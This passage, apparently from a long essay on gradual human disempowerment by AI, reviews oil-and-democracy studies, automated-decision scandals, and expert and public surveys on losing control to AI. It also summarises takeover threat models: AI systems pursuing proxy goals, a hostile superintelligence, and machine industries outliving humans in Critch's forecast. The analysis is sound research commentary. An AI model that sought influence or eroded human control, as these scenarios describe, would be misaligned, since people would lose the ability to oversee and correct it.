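None of these cases tests the claim that states serve people because states need them. Oil states provide a rough test because they need less from taxpayers.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some support for several explanations, including low taxes, which give people less reason to demand a say, and more spending on security forces. A weakness of such comparisons is that a badly governed country may depend on oil because it failed to develop anything else. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui partly avoided this problem by studying how much oil countries discovered, which depends a good deal on geology. A discovery of 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, left a country's level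 of democracy almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that each country should be compared with its own past, and they followed countries over long periods, some back to 1800. Countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in some analyses they became more democratic. If oil states were mostly authoritarian before they found oil, oil can't have made them authoritarian.

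Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the relationship between oil and democracy changed during the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until many governments nationalised the industry. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy after that. This reconciliation is plausible and fits the theory, since oil should free a government from its taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But this means the evidence for the effect comes mainly from a few decades and a limited group of countries. I think it moderately supports the claim that revenue matters, and gives much less support to the idea that revenue decides everything.

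Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. An optimist could therefore expect established democracies to survive AI revenue. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, and taxes them heavily. Oil also can't replace soldiers or clerks as advanced AI can, so the comparison with oil understates the danger in that respect. It may overstate the danger in another, because oil comes out of the ground in one place, where a ruler can seize it, while AI income could be spread across many firms and owners or arise in a different country. If it arose in a different country, some governments would lose their tax base and have no other revenue to replace it.

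### The cases that nobody hears about

The Australian and Dutch scandals are well documented because people exposed them and the governments eventually gave way. A handover that caused harm few people noticed, or that nobody managed to reverse, would be much less likely to lead to an inquiry.

| Case | What alerted people | Time from serious criticism to correction |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Letters demanding money | About three years |
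| Dutch childcare benefits | Letters demanding money | At least two years |
| Crash of 6 May 2010 | Prices on a screen | Seconds for the pause, five weeks for the first new rule |
| Mathematics | Published proofs | New conference rules within months, no reversal |

In each case people could see a sign that a decision had gone wrong. But the man with the bad knee received no demand for money, and he has no way to find out that a specialist would have seen him.

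The correction times are probably misleading as well. Suppose ten agencies adopt harmful systems, five abandon them after four years, and the other five never do. Anyone who studied only the known reversals would conclude that agencies take four years to correct themselves. Leaving out the agencies that never reverse makes handovers look easier to undo than they are.

Handovers that work well don't lead to inquiries. Many governments, for example, fill in parts of people's tax returns automatically, and this has worked well without prompting a Royal Commission. So the cases in this section can't show what fraction of handovers go wrong, and choosing only scandals makes delegation look more harmful than it is.

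The Robodebt Commission recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body could help with both problems if it picked systems at random instead of waiting for complaints. At the hospital, its auditors could take a hundred referrals the software had rejected, ask specialists to reassess them, and call the patients to ask how they were doing.

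## What experts and the public expect

Auditors can check only decisions that machines have already made, so researchers and pollsters have asked people how much control they expect to keep in the future.

### Experts on control in 2035

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether AI systems in 2035 would be designed to let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Anderson and Rainie (2023) report in *The Future of Human Agency* that 56% said no and 44% said yes.

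The pessimists mostly argued that the companies and governments running these systems have little reason to give users more control. They also expected people to keep choosing convenience. Paul Jones, an information scientist, pointed out that people can override a search engine's default settings but mostly don't. Others thought the systems were becoming too complex for users to direct.

The optimists expected customers to demand control and companies to supply it. They also expected laws, social norms and education to catch up, as they had with earlier technologies. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, thought AI would support decisions about life and health without taking them over completely. The argument about customers is weaker where people can't tell whether they have any control, as with the man with the bad knee.

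The 56% is weak evidence of what experts in general believed. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, the organisers emailed more than 10,000 people, encouraged them to share the link, and got 540 replies. They warn that the results represent only the people who answered, who were not a random sample. There was about one reply for every 20 invitations, and people who already worried about the subject may well have been more likely to respond.

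The question was also ambiguous. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who took part, noted in a post also called *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) that it could be about whether such technology is possible, whether some of it will exist, or whether most technology will be like that. Downes expected the technology to exist but wasn't sure that people would use it, and someone with that view could honestly choose either answer. Pew also describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" to have control, so the figure may include people who hope for control without expecting it.

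### What changed in later surveys

Elon University has since asked experts and the American public related questions. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the expert survey in the third row of the table. *Public opinion on being human in 2035 topline* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) and *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) report the two public polls.

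| Who answered | When | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| 540 experts | June to August 2022 | 56%: people won't easily control most technology-aided decisions in 2035 |
| 1,005 US adults | July 2025 | 49%: AI will mostly harm people's ability to act independently (11%: mostly improve it) |
| 386 experts | December 2025 to February 2026 | 56%: AI will influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions |
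| 1,505 US adults | May 2026 | 64%: AI will undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning |

The two expert surveys both produced a figure of 56% by coincidence. The earlier question was about control, while the later one covered any influence. For example, a driver who uses satellite navigation lets a machine influence every journey but still decides where to go. The later sample also wasn't random, with 386 replies to more than 4,000 invitations. So the two surveys can't show whether experts have become more pessimistic.

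The main change between 2022 and 2026 was in Elon's question, which went from whether users would have control to how well people would cope. In 2026, 82% of the experts expected AI to have a significantly larger role within ten years. About half expected people to be at least somewhat resilient, while 45% expected little or no resilience. The experts wanted institutions to take most of the responsibility, for example by giving people ways to contest automated decisions and by keeping AI out of some kinds of work. One of them, the AI researcher Helen Edwards, recommended "choosing to care about things that resist measurement", which is close to the worry behind premise 3.

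Many of the experts also thought that most people would accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need for resilience. Only 31% expected people to be more dissatisfied than satisfied with AI. Most people would be content with AI if the gradual argument were right, but also if AI were simply useful.

*Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (Elon News Network, 2026) reports that experts see slow loss of control as a bigger risk than sudden disaster. But their greater worry about lost agency comes from their essays, and the main numerical results don't compare the two dangers. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), one respondent complained that the questions seemed to assume humans would still exist, and thought people could lose all their power either quickly or gradually.

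The public has been gloomier than the experts. According to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public fears about the impact of AI systems*, American adults expected AI to do more harm than good to all 12 human capacities on Elon University's list, while experts expected this for nine. The public survey is also a more reliable measure of opinion because its sample came from a probability-based panel, as described in SSRS's *Public views on being human in 2035*.

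### Whether AI researchers expect a gradual loss

The best-known surveys of AI researchers don't separate gradual loss of control from takeover. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. Half of those who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A researcher who expects machines to kill everyone and one who expects people to live comfortably without any influence could give the same answer.

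Globaia's *How It Could Go* reports that the median doubled to 10% in the next survey, of 1,580 researchers in December 2024. Researchers' views may have changed, but wording can have an equally large effect. In the 2023 survey, another version of the question, which specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, had a median of 10%, although it covered fewer ways for things to go wrong.

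*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which is smaller and older, does ask about the gradual path separately. It was sent in August 2020 to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents estimated the probability of each of several scenarios, assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. One scenario was Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which the survey described as AI systems pursuing easy-to-measure goals until people permanently lose some influence over the future. Others included a takeover by a single hostile superintelligence, and Part II, in which many AI systems seek influence and people lose all of theirs.

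The median probability for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, so these researchers as a group considered the gradual path about as likely as the superintelligence scenario, which had received far more attention. Individuals disagreed widely, and for every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

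These figures are shares of the total risk of an AI catastrophe, which was not specified in the question. Someone who puts that risk at 20% and attributes 10% of it to the gradual path gives that path a 2% chance. The survey also excluded any gradual loss of control too mild to count as an existential catastrophe. It is more than six years old, and its organisers say they would now do many things differently. A similar survey today would be much more useful, especially if it also asked about losses of control that people might survive or reverse.

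*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. They could hold that view because they fear a takeover, misuse or gradual disempowerment, so the result doesn't show how many are worried about the last of these.

### Critch's forecast

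In 2024, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the "production web" story, published one of the few numerical forecasts for the gradual path in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. Critch estimated about a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs) and die out as a result. Critch gave a further 50% chance that people would survive that stage but gradually cede control of the Earth to machines and then die out, which left a 15% chance of survival.

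Critch's 50% estimate is more extreme than it looks, because Critch expects only 65% of possible futures to avoid the first danger, and about 77% of those (50 divided by 65) to end in gradual extinction. Gradual extinction also makes up about 59% of Critch's total risk, roughly five times the median share in the 2020 survey, although the survey's scenario isn't identical to Critch's.

Critch gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before the end of 2029. The forecast assumes that, as in the production web, the industries machines need would then grow until they could run without people, while health care, farming and other industries that serve only humans declined. Pollution, exhausted resources or war would eventually kill everyone, with the last people probably dying in the 2040s. Critch expected that obedient AI wouldn't prevent this, because between 1% and 10% of humanity would tolerate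 the process and gain power from it for a while.

Critch's evidence for this willingness comes from talking to hundreds of colleagues. Critch thought that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were fine with causing human extinction in pursuit of other goals. That is disturbing if true, but it's one person's impression of one profession. Even at the top of Critch's range, nine in ten would not go along with the process. The forecast therefore requires that they have too little leverage to stop it, which Kulveit and colleagues predict but can't yet demonstrate.

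One reader objected that machines advanced enough to replace whole industries would probably have caused a faster catastrophe already, so gradual loss of control would add no further danger. This is a good objection if the machines are disobedient, but if they do what their owners want, people could survive the arrival of AGI and still risk losing control gradually.

Critch asked readers to treat the numbers as a forecast they could change, and co-founded a health-care company partly to strengthen an industry that serves people. A forecast that readers can change is hard to score, since humanity's survival could mean either that the warning worked or that the danger was never that large.

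Other forecasters have been less specific about the path. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, reports that David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. A loss that soon would leave little time for the slow decline described in Part I.

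Sceptics give far lower numbers. Globaia reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. Critch's total of 85% is more than 200 times the superforecasters' figure, so at least one side must be badly wrong about extinction. But these numbers leave out futures in which people survive without much influence, so someone could accept the 0.38% and still think relative disempowerment is likely.

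### Which decisions the public wants to keep

Americans object to giving some tasks to AI much more than others. Pew asked about 11,000 adults in December 2022 whether AI should make final hiring decisions, and 71% opposed the idea while 7% favoured it. Sixty per cent said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose illness and recommend treatment, but 65% would want AI to help screen them for skin cancer. In a 2025 Pew poll, about two thirds said AI should have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. These answers roughly fit Boyd's distinction between result and process, though people may object to automated hiring mainly because they think it would be unfair.

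Many people also want their sense of purpose to be their own work. In a March 2026 Verasight poll of 1,000 American adults (*Nearly half doubt a sense of purpose found with AI*), 45% doubted that a purpose they had clarified with AI would still feel like theirs, and 22% thought it would.

People are less guarded in practice. In Elon's May 2026 poll, 43% of language model users used the models for major decisions, and 73% followed AI recommendations at least sometimes. Similarly, about half the participants in the die-roll experiments delegated a task that most later said they would rather do themselves. But people who ask for advice can still make the decision themselves, and 66% of users in the poll said they checked answers against other sources.

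People also worry more about others than about themselves. In the same poll, 55% of adults weren't confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, but 8% of users said AI had made their own critical thinking worse and 42% said it had improved. The first answer is about everyone's future and the second is about users' own experience so far, so the two don't strictly conflict. But users' self-reports are weak evidence, as they were in Anthropic's survey.

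Reports of satisfaction have the same problem. In MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026*, 79% of 1,025 Americans said AI had influenced their life positively, and about 4% said negatively. This is good evidence that most people don't feel harmed, but it does little to refute the gradual argument, which already includes the claim that handovers usually benefit the people who make them (premise 1).

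### What polls can reveal about resistance

Most polls about losing control of AI cover more dramatic scenarios than gradual delegation. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 63% of 1,770 American adults thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll that offered Americans two worries, neither of them gradual delegation. Fifty-two per cent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

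These polls are better evidence about resistance. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Politicians who wanted to limit AI would start with a lot of public support. But telling a pollster that you support a rule takes no effort, and a safety standard for powerful models wouldn't have stopped the hospital's managers from dropping the objection step.

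A survey of expectations or wishes can't establish whether people are losing control, since respondents may fear a process that isn't happening or fail to notice one that is. If the hospital surveyed the patients its specialists had treated, most would probably be pleased with the short wait, but the survey would leave out the man with the bad knee because no specialist had treated him.
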